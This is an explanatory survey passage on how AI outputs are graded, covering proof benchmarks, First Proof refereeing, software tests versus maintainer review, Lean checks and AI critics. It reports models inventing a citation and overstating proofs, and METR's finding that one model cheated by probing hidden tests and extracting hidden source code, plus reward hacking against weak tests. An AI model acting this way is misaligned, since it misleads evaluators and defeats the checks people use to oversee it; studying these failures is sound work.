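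Only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions included a statement that the model hadn't solved the problem, and 109 of those came from o3. The models tested are now outdated, and the gap may be smaller for newer ones, but the comparison still shows that final-answer accuracy can't replace a check of the reasoning.

Verdicts on whole proofs were enough to train a useful automatic grader. Training on the corpus, without any step labels, raised a small model's agreement with the judges from 70.7% to 83.8%. GPT-5 reached 89.3% without this training, close to the agreement between two judges. However, three of the four models tested on their own proofs judged them less accurately than other models' proofs. For example, o3 was 76.9% accurate on its own proofs and 85% to 88% accurate on the other models' proofs.

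In another experiment, o4-mini wrote eight proofs for each of several hard problems and then had to choose the best. A random choice was correct about 26% of the time. Choosing by score raised this to 36%, and comparing the proofs in pairs raised it to 47%, so more than half of the proofs chosen by comparison were still wrong.

### Why good averages can hide bad grades

Luong and colleagues at Google DeepMind had experts grade proofs on the IMO's scale from 0 to 7. Their IMO-ProofBench has 30 basic and 30 advanced problems. Fourteen models attempted all 60, producing 840 solutions. The guidelines suggested 7 for a complete proof, 6 for one with minor errors, 1 for some relevant progress and 0 for none, but graders could use any whole number on the scale.

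An automatic grader based on Gemini 2.5 Pro then scored the same solutions using a reference solution and problem-specific guidelines. Its average score for each model correlated with the experts' average at 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. Across 170 internal models that Google built while preparing for the 2025 IMO, the correlation on the advanced problems was 0.87.

These figures are about models' averages, in which individual errors can cancel, as with FActScore's automatic grader. If the errors are independent and average out to zero, the expected correlation is

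r = √(V/(V + σ²/n))

where V is the variance of the models' true averages, σ is the standard deviation of the grader's error on one proof, and n is the number of proofs per model. On the advanced problems, the experts' averages for the 14 models had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, so V is 1.44. Suppose the grader's error on a single proof has a standard deviation of 2.5 points, which is a lot on a seven-point scale. Then σ²/n is 6.25/30, or 0.21, and r is 0.93, the same as the correlation that Luong and colleagues report.

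The real grader may well have been more accurate than that, since other faults, such as harshness towards one model's style, also lower the correlation. But the correlation alone can't rule out a grader that inaccurate. A grader that gave every proof two points too many would still have a perfect correlation. The formula may also explain why the correlation was lower for the internal models. If their averages had a standard deviation of 0.8 points instead of 1.2, the same grader's correlation would be 0.87.

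Results for individual proofs were much weaker. Luong and colleagues asked models to sort 1,000 graded solutions into four categories of roughly equal size, and the best model chose the experts' category 54.0% of the time. This task was harder because the models had no reference solution or guidelines. Even with both, the automatic grader sometimes missed large logical errors or marked down correct but unconventional proofs. Short final answers were far easier to check, and a similar grader matched the experts on 791 of 800 solutions. Luong and colleagues recommend using the proof grader alongside human checks when individual grades matter.

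Scores on published problems can also overstate how well a model reasons about new ones. Grok 4 Heavy scored 76.2% on six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad but 11.1% on 18 that IMO medallists had written for the benchmark. Luong and colleagues suspect overfitting. It therefore helps to test models on problems whose solutions nobody has published.

### First Proof's unvetted first round

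First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, uses problems from their unpublished work. On 5 February 2026, eleven mathematicians posted ten *lemmas*, minor results used to prove a larger theorem, and gave the public a week to solve them with AI. They had planned an informal experiment, with no grading and no control over how much people helped the models.

The First Proof organisers' own tests produced a confident proof for every problem, but only two were correct, according to Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. OpenAI posted ten solutions, made with some feedback from mathematicians, and believed six were probably correct. Other mathematicians soon found possible holes in at least one of the six.

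Estimates of how many of the ten problems were solved varied. Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* gives at least six, and adds that the organisers found some solutions "nearly impossible to vet for correctness". Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, put the total at perhaps eight, and said there were also thousands of pages of "garbage". In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, he describes models that overstate a published result or bury a crucial mistake in a tedious calculation.

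### The second batch, with referees

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second batch, in June 2026, for which the organisers ran the tests themselves and recruited 30 expert referees. Each contributor supplied a problem with an unpublished proof of at most eight pages, and another expert checked the proof. Contributors also tried their problems on leading models, under an arrangement that stopped the companies from keeping the text. The organisers dropped two problems at this stage because the answer followed quickly from published work.

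Four AI systems then had 24 hours to solve ten problems without human help, in at most 12 pages each. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three were *harnesses*, programs that call a model many times and check its work. The organisers replaced the systems' names with those of animals, and two or three referees read each solution during a two-day meeting at Harvard. Referees could ask one another to clarify the mathematics but had to reach their own verdicts. The editors then combined the reports into one of four grades:

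- *essentially flawless*, if any remaining objections were about style;
- *minor revisions*, for a few errors that are easy to correct;
- *major revisions*, for a flaw that would take significant work to fix;
- *reject*, if the strategy couldn't clearly be saved.

The line between minor and major revisions is the hardest to draw. The editors told referees to treat a gap as minor if they were so sure a competent mathematician could fix it that nobody would need to check the correction. A correct and comprehensible proof got at least "minor revisions", even if its writing or citations were bad.

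| System | Flawless | Minor | Major | Reject | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and others) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Of the 39 solutions (ProofCouncil lost one to a technical fault), 17 got one of the top two grades, and these covered seven of the ten problems. ProofCouncil's proof about a randomly disturbed heat equation impressed the referees most. It used a different method from the human solution and established a stronger intermediate result. No system made substantial progress on the metric geometry problem.

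### What the referees found

The solutions often explained routine steps in great detail and the difficult step too briefly. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to the geometry problem cited a theorem from an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the problem, then deduced the result in a few lines. The paper contains no such theorem, and the model had invented a statement almost equivalent to the one it had to prove. All three referees noticed, but a reader who didn't look up the citation would have seen a short, valid deduction.

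In its solution to the heat-equation problem, the same model cited a real result but claimed that it held everywhere, when it holds only *almost* everywhere (outside a set of probability zero). That exception was the whole difficulty of the problem. Abouzaid and colleagues say that a non-expert would find the error hard to isolate.

The disagreements the editors describe were between neighbouring grades. One referee called ProofCouncil's solution to the first problem essentially flawless, while the other wanted minor revisions to the wording. On a problem about matroids, the referees debated whether the solution deserved "major revisions" or "reject", because it relied on a claim wrongly presented as a known fact. To grade a gap like this, an expert has to do some new mathematics. The referees thought the claim was probably true and spent a long time looking for a proof. They found some ideas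 but judged that a proof would take substantial work, and the editors rejected the solution.

A solution could also pass even if a journal wouldn't have accepted it. One problem was a variant of a question about how short a paper Möbius band can be, which Richard Schwartz had answered in a recent paper. Three systems solved it by adapting his proof, in places line by line, and two of them didn't cite him at all. The referees considered this unacceptable, but the mathematics was correct, so all three got "minor revisions". One of the referees was evidently Schwartz, who had also set the problem, so he was well qualified to spot the copying but had a personal stake in judging it.

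Sometimes the referees also had to decide what counted as an answer. One question asked for which probabilities an inequality holds, and nobody knows the full answer. The human solution proved the inequality for all probabilities up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil missed that result but proved the inequality for two families of larger values, one of them apparently new. All three referees recommended minor revisions. A rater comparing ProofCouncil's solution with a reference answer might have failed it.

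### Penalties for wrong proofs

The scoring changed with the third batch, published on 14 October 2026. Thirty referees gave separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution, so a correct proof could lose marks for copying without losing credit for its mathematics. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, explains that wrong solutions could now get negative scores for correctness, while blank submissions and admitted partial results got zero.

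The scale runs from −1 to 1. Suppose a right proof scores 1 and a wrong one −1, and a system thinks its proof has a probability p of being right. Its expected score is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

which is above zero only if p is more than one half. In the second batch, a wrong proof cost the system nothing, even though two or three experts had to read it. The new rule passes some of that cost back to the system.

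A solution counted as correct if its average score was at least 0.5. ProofCouncil passed on nine problems, GPT-6 Astra on seven, MerLean (another academic harness) on four, and Humanize, which used an open-weight model, on none. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Anthropic's entry, Siege, declined to answer five problems and passed on three of the five it attempted. *From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the second and third batches, because the problems and the scoring changed.

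The solutions were well ahead in correctness compared with citation and exposition. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, according to First Proof (2026), and a third of ProofCouncil's solutions got negative average scores for exposition. Poor exposition makes it harder to check whether a proof is correct. In the second batch, a referee described one flawless proof as "quite difficult to check line-by-line" because its technical arguments were so entangled and unmotivated.

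### When every step passes and the proof fails

Judging an argument by process labels assumes that it is sound if all its steps are. That holds for the syrup calculation, where each step has one obvious purpose, but a proof can consist entirely of true statements and still not prove the theorem. In the second batch, the UCLA system responded to the geometry problem by proving a different, weaker theorem. For the heat equation, it listed conditions that would settle the question but, as its answer acknowledged, never showed that any of them held. A rater who checked only whether each line followed from earlier ones could have approved nearly all of both solutions. Step labels, like error annotation, also have trouble with omissions, such as a missing case in a proof by cases.

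Besides checking each step, a rater needs to judge whether the steps together establish what the problem asked for. The First Proof referees and the Open Proof Corpus judges did this, but a set of process labels may not show whether the steps do so.

Length makes both kinds of checking harder. A rater who labels each step correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, has only a 37% chance of checking a sound 100-step proof without raising a false objection. In practice, a careful referee rechecks each doubtful step, which removes most false objections but takes time.

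Few people can do this work. First Proof needed several rounds of invitations to find three referees for each problem. If all 30 referees spent both days of the June meeting grading, they spent about one and a half person-days on each of the 39 solutions, none of which was longer than 12 pages.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* notes that mathematicians still have to assess them. At First Proof's rate, this would take one person about 1,100 working days, or five years, assuming that person could understand them all. Many of the manuscripts come with machine-checked proofs, which should reduce the work. The blog post *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi, 2026) reports that three manuscripts have already been withdrawn, none of which had a machine-checked proof.

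## Tests and formal checks compared with human review

A program can check a model's formal proof, run its code against tests, or compare its final answer with an answer key. These checks take seconds, give the same result every time, and are unaffected by a warm tone. But people write the tests, the answer key and the formal statement to be proved, and they decide whether passing counts as success.

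Suppose a clinic wants a program that turns a child's weight into a dose of the paracetamol syrup from the earlier example. Its only test is that a weight of 12 kg must give 7.5 ml. A program that returns 7.5 for every child will pass. A test can also reject a correct program. If it looks for a function named `dose_ml`, but the request never mentioned that name, a correct program that uses `syrup_dose` will fail.

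Such mistakes do more damage when the test is part of training. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model attempts a task, a program checks the result, and the training algorithm makes the model more likely to produce attempts that pass. The result of this check replaces the score that a reward model would have predicted. The reward doesn't depend on anyone's taste, but a model training on the clinic's test would receive the full reward for answering 7.5 ml every time.

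### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Maintainers of open-source software projects provide a second check on code that passes its tests. They decide which proposed changes to accept, and they want code that works and that other people can read and extend.

*Research Update* (2025), from METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, compares tests with human review on 18 tasks from two large projects. The tasks had taken human developers 1.3 hours on average. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted them without seeing the original developers' tests. About 38% of its attempts passed those tests (confidence interval 19% to 57%). The researchers reviewed 15 attempts by hand and judged that none was ready to add to the project without changes.

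| Problem | Attempts that failed the tests (11) | Attempts that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems | 64% | 50% |

Passing the tests was associated with a working core function but with little else, though a single attempt changes the figures in the last column by 25 percentage points. METR suggests that training on verifiable rewards could widen the gap between core function and other qualities, because a program can check whether a function works far more easily than whether its documentation is good. The researchers estimated that the passing attempts needed another 26 minutes of human work on average, about a third of the time the original developers had spent. These estimates are rough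 and came from people who didn't maintain the projects, and a project with lower standards might have accepted some of the attempts.

METR's larger comparison, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), answers some of these doubts. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) It uses SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks from open-source Python projects, each with hidden tests. Four active maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes by five AI models. Most of these changes had passed the tests. The researchers didn't tell the maintainers who had written each change, and mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted.

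The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human-written changes, so the researchers divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. A model with a raw rate of 34%, for example, gets an adjusted rate of 50%. The adjusted rates were still about 24 percentage points below the test scores on average, compared with 35 points before the adjustment. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. LeadDev, a trade publication, reports that maintainers rejected between half and two-thirds of the passing changes, depending on the model.

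The adjustment is uncertain because it is based on 47 changes. The true acceptance rate for human work could be between about 55% and 81%, which would put the adjusted rate in the example between 42% and 62%. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty.

Maintainers rejected some changes because they didn't fix the problem or broke other code, which the tests should have caught. They rejected others for poor quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. To allow for strict reviewers, METR also counted a change as a success if its reviewer thought it more than 80% of the way to acceptance. About 85% of the human-written changes met this looser standard, but the models' scores were still about half their test scores.

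The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because each had a single attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a reviewer's comments. METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't have fixed the problems. All five models are from 2024 and 2025. Still, the choice of judge greatly affects the result. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and eight minutes when judged by the maintainers.

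### When the tests are wrong

METR's main analysis assumes that maintainers would have rejected every change that failed the tests. The maintainers reviewed 31 failed changes, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid change for only one task. A sample that small is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%, and on harder tasks, faulty tests often cause the failures.

Three audits from 2026 show how often this happens: OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*; OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which covers a successor called SWE-bench Pro; and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, which covers very difficult mathematics problems. Their sampling methods differ, which affects what one can infer about each benchmark as a whole.

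| Benchmark | Problems examined | Reason for the choice | Found flawed | Share of the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 | OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 attempts | 82 | At least 16% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 286 of 731 | An automatic filter flagged them | 200 or 249 | At least 27% or 34% |
| FrontierMath | All 350 | Epoch reviewed the whole set | 147 | 42% |

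At least six software engineers examined each of 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They found that 35.5% had tests that were too narrow and required details the task didn't specify. One task is to make a program read Python's type hints, and its tests require a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. Another 18.8% had tests that were too wide. In one, the description covers a single bug, but the tests cover three that the original developer had fixed together. Including miscellaneous flaws, 59.4% of the tasks had problems.

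That percentage doesn't apply to the other 362 tasks, because OpenAI picked tasks that o3, a strong model, kept failing, and those are more likely to have unfair tests. This selection would also have excluded most tests that are too lenient, because o3 would have passed them.

If the 82 flawed tasks were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but the description omitted. The parameter came from release notes in its training data. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions from memory. High scores therefore partly measured what a model had seen in training.

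OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. A team of AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, classed 200 of the flagged tasks as broken. Five engineers per task, working separately, classed 249 as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken, not counting any flaws among the 445 tasks the filter hadn't flagged.

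*SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong about an independent audit of the whole set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. OpenAI's estimate also counted tests that accept incomplete work. Without those, the agents' figure is 23.3% and the engineers' is 24.7%, which are closer to the audit's range.

The best models were passing 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks are broken, solving every sound task would earn 70%, so at least ten points of that score came from broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks had lenient tests, and on others a model may have guessed or remembered the hidden requirement. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

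FrontierMath shows that an answer key can be just as unreliable. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted its problems, which typically take a specialist several hours to solve. The model submits a short piece of code that returns its answer, and a program marks that answer right or wrong. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, after a human review, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

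Correcting the errors in FrontierMath's problems raised models' scores but left their ranking broadly unchanged, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch's announcements. Errors that lower every model's score by about the same amount don't change the ranking, so a flawed answer key can still show which model is better while understating how good they all are. A flawed key would do more harm in training, where the model learns from each wrong grade.

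Experts approved both SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath before release, and three engineers independently screened every SWE-bench Verified task. Narrow tests are probably easy to miss because they look sensible beside the original developer's solution and only show their fault when someone solves the task another way. Models now produce many such attempts, which are a good place for human auditors to start looking for faulty tests.

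### When a pass shouldn't count

A model can also pass a sound test without doing the task. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

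| How METR scores a cheating attempt | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

All three rows use the same attempts by the model. They differ only in what people decided to count as success, and that decision changes the estimate by a factor of more than 20. METR doesn't consider any of the figures robust. The interval in the second row is very wide because leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the longest tasks.

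How best to score cheating depends on the purpose of the evaluation. An employer who wants a working program should count it as failure. For someone worried about what the model is capable of, counting it as failure may underestimate the model, which might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Every option except counting cheating as success requires someone to notice it. In training with verifiable rewards, an undetected cheat receives the same reward as an honest solution.

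METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but it also says the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### What Lean guarantees

Formal proof avoids many of the weaknesses of human review and software tests. Lean is a programming language in which people or models can write a theorem and its proof so precisely that a computer can check every step. A small core program, the kernel, accepts the proof only if each step follows from Lean's rules and the stated assumptions. Confident prose and length don't affect the result. A formal proof also covers every case in the statement, while software tests try only a limited number of inputs.

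noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), from a company's website, describes two loopholes that are easy to close. An author can leave a gap in a proof with the keyword `sorry` or add a convenient assumption as an axiom. Lean can list everything a theorem depends on, so a reader can check for both.

Checking whether a formal statement matches what its author meant is harder than checking its proof. Lean would accept a proof that "every baby who is both under three months and over a year old can safely take paracetamol", which is true because no such baby exists. In research mathematics, an impossible condition may depend on several layers of definitions, and finding it takes someone who knows both the subject and the formal language.

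A formal proof can also fail to match the paper it accompanies. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which carries a million-dollar prize. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that an unreleased model had produced a proof that the equations for fluid flow can develop a singularity (a point where they break down) in finite time. The proof came with a formal version written in Lean.

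According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof doesn't match the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the theorem is probably true, but Lean hasn't checked the written argument that mathematicians would study to learn why.

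### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 problems and, in October 2026, released 722 manuscripts that it produced, covering 372 families of related results, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If each family has one main result, roughly 216 families still depend on human readers.

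OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts less than 24 hours after releasing them, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* explains that a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, and says it found the problems in an internal audit. These 17 manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release, which is a minimum for the share with problems because outside experts had hardly begun to read it.

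The early verdicts that Infobae collects vary widely. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the proofs without a Lean version. Michael Douglas of Harvard welcomed a new era for mathematics. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University found some of the texts so bad that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them. Hector Pasten, in Chile, thought more highly of how the texts he looked at cited other people's work.

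Each of these is a first impression of a few manuscripts rather than a referee's report, so together they provide little evidence about the overall error rate. Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. Outsiders would need those failed attempts to estimate how often the model writes a convincing but wrong proof.

A Lean proof can establish that a result is true, but it wouldn't have answered Bauerschmidt's complaint, because experts may still be unable to follow the written argument. It also can't show that the result is new or important, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* points out.

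### Different errors, and when to use both

A flawed test gives the same wrong result on every run, so rerunning it doesn't help, and a model in training can learn to exploit it. Reviewers are less consistent. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the changes their own projects had accepted, and a second reviewer would have caught some of those mistakes. Reviewers can also object to something nobody thought to test. In the audit of SWE-bench Pro, engineers and AI agents disagreed most about lenient tests, which the engineers named as the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%.

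The overlap between the errors of tests and human reviewers determines whether it helps to require approval from both. Suppose 100 of 200 programs are correct. The tests accept 90 of the correct programs and 20 of the incorrect ones, and a reviewer working alone would accept 80 of the correct programs and 30 of the incorrect ones.

| Who must accept the program | Right programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Share of accepted programs that are right |
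|---|---|---|---|
| The tests | 90 | 20 | 82% |
| The reviewer | 80 | 30 | 73% |
| Both, if their errors are independent | 72 | 6 | 92% |
| Both, if the reviewer misses every fault the tests miss | 72 | 20 | 78% |

If the reviewer's errors are independent of the tests' errors, adding the reviewer removes 14 of the 20 wrong programs that passed the tests. In the last row, the reviewer removes none of them and rejects 18 correct programs, so the tests alone would have done better. Real cases fall between these two. The programming raters in Wen and colleagues' study relied on a few simple tests of their own, so they would have missed many of the same errors as an equally simple automatic test.

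Reviewers are most useful when they look at what automated checks can't assess. For code, they can compare the tests with the original request, examine how the model passed them, and judge whether another developer could maintain the result. They should also read a sample of the failures, since otherwise nobody will notice when a test rejects good work. A human grader adds little when a question has a single numerical answer and a well-checked answer key.

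When a proof is formalized, the kernel can check the long proof itself, so experts can focus on the statement and definitions. OpenAI arranged a similar division of work for a result it announced in late October 2026, which would overturn the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long computers must take to solve certain puzzles. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI published both the written proof and a Lean version at the request of three computer scientists who had agreed to examine the result. Two of them, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999, so they are unusually well placed to judge whether the formal statement contradicts what they meant.

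## Raters assisted by AI critiques and debates

Test suites and proof checkers don't cover most of what people ask language models, and experts are scarce. In assisted evaluation, a person still gives the verdict, but an AI model helps by criticising the output, finding evidence or arguing about the answer. This assumes that errors are easier to confirm than to find. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bug in a program.

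### Finding an error and confirming one

Suppose the clinic's dose program ignores everything after the decimal point in a child's weight. It passes any test that uses whole-number weights, and a rater could read the code for half an hour without noticing the bug. A *critic*, a model that writes critiques, comments: "Enter 9.8 kg. The program returns 5.6 ml, which is the dose for 9 kg, instead of 6.1 ml." The rater enters the weight, calculates the correct dose and confirms the bug within a minute. If the critic had invented the bug, the same check would have exposed that.

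When a critic says that an answer left something out, confirming the error takes almost as much knowledge as finding it. Suppose the critic objects that some advice about a baby's fever "fails to ask whether the baby was born early". The rater can see that the advice doesn't ask this, but whether it should have is a medical question, and a rater who didn't think of premature birth probably can't answer it. A complaint that the advice doesn't ask about pets would look just as well founded to that rater.

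An AI critic's output is even harder to interpret when the critic reports no problems, because the rater has no claim to check and can only rely on its past record.

### Sandwiching

To test whether assistance works, researchers need tasks that the raters can't check but someone else can. In *sandwiching*, which Cotra proposed in 2021, they choose a task at which a model is more capable than typical people but less capable than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable answers with help from the model but not from experts, who then score the results. The non-experts are in the position of people supervising a system that knows more than they do, but the experts can catch their mistakes.

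Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simplified version at Anthropic, using an existing answer key instead of the experts. Participants could question a chatbot freely while answering 100 multiple-choice questions. One group answered exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark of school and professional subjects. The other answered questions from QuALITY, the reading test in Wen and colleagues' study, with five minutes per question, which isn't enough to read a whole story.

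| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| The model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, voting | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than people alone or the model alone, so they must have caught some of its mistakes. On QuALITY, they asked the model for a quotation and then looked for it in the story. On MMLU, they asked about each option separately, restarting the conversation each time, which exposed inconsistencies. They learned to trust the model on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning.

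The results come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues had dropped a fifth person from each group because these two scored 84% and 89% without help, above the model's best results. They were too skilled to count as non-experts, but removing them also made it harder to see cases in which the model's help was useless. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which strategies worked in a way that someone supervising a model on unsolved problems couldn't.

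The participants' combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, but 19% of those answers were wrong. Some of the errors came from plausible claims by the model that the participants had no way to check.

### What critics find and what they invent

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI asked raters to list the flaws in short summaries of one aspect of a text. In half of the conditions, raters also saw eight critiques from a model and could adopt any of them with a click. Some summaries came from the model, some from people doing an honest job, and some from people who deliberately included a subtle flaw and so knew what a careful rater should find.

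Raters found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. They criticised 78% of the model's own summaries with help and 54% without. The work took about as long either way, apart from the time they spent writing down the extra critiques.

The writers of the misleading summaries also judged whether each critique was valid. The proportion judged valid was similar with the critic's help (about 71%) and without it (73%), but the number of valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96 with help. This implies that invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39. Raters edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted.

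Saunders and colleagues also found that their models could often identify a bad answer without being able to write a critique explaining why it was bad. This gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. When a model correctly flags an answer but can't explain the problem, the rater has no critique to check.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the method to programming in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to comment on code that ChatGPT had written. To get code with known faults, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs and describe each one. The contractors had access to a critic and tried to choose bugs that it missed in at least one of three attempts.

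Contractors from the same pool then reviewed code, either alone or with pre-filled comments from CriticGPT that they could keep, edit or delete. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per review. Other contractors were given a description of the known bug and rated the reviews without knowing who or what had written them.

Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than unaided reviewers. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because people wrote shorter reviews, and partly because they didn't know the relevant code libraries. On bugs ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones 63% of the time.

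The critics also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did. Reviewers who worked with CriticGPT wrote more complete reviews than reviewers working alone, and made fewer false or trivial complaints than CriticGPT alone. But their reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's own, so the reviewers seem to have helped mostly by deleting bad comments. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports a modest overall benefit, with assisted people outperforming unassisted people 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no benefit.

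McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless". When the critic flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases found that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% got similarly poor ratings. This comparison exaggerates how much the critiques helped, because the 24% comes only from answers the critic had flagged. An unaided reviewer might also have found more than 6% of those answers faulty. The critic was at least useful for choosing which answers to review again.

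### When a critic makes the labels worse

A critic that raises more complaints will catch more real errors and also raise more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this tradeoff by generating many critiques and choosing between them with a score that included a bonus for each passage criticised. A larger bonus produced longer critiques that reported more real bugs and more invented ones. They didn't know which setting would produce the best training labels.

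The best setting depends partly on how common errors are. In an invented example, a rater working alone rejects 40% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. With a critic, the same rater rejects 70% of wrong answers but also 15% of right ones. The table counts the mistaken labels in a batch of 1,000 answers.

| Wrong answers in the batch | Mistaken labels without the critic | Mistaken labels with the critic |
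|---|---|---|
| 500 | 300 missed + 25 false alarms = 325 | 150 missed + 75 false alarms = 225 |
| 100 | 60 missed + 45 false alarms = 105 | 30 missed + 135 false alarms = 165 |

The critic removes 100 mistakes from the first batch and adds 60 to the second, although its effect on the rater is the same in both. If e is the share of answers that are wrong, it reduces the number of mistaken labels when

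e × (rise in detections) > (1 − e) × (rise in false alarms)

Here the rises are 0.30 and 0.10, so the critic helps only if more than a quarter of the answers are wrong. A critic that helped with an early model could therefore make the labels less accurate for a better one.

Missed errors and false alarms may not matter equally. In the second batch, the critic prevents 30 missed errors but causes 90 extra false alarms, which is worthwhile if missing an error is more than three times as bad as rejecting a good answer. That is probably the case when the answers give medicine doses for babies, but not when they are wedding toasts.

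Counting mistakes also doesn't show whether they follow a pattern. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may remove some human biases but introduce new ones, and that a consistent bias in the labels could harm the trained model. For instance, if a critic always objects to a harmless way of writing loops, the model will learn to avoid it.

### Debate over a hidden text

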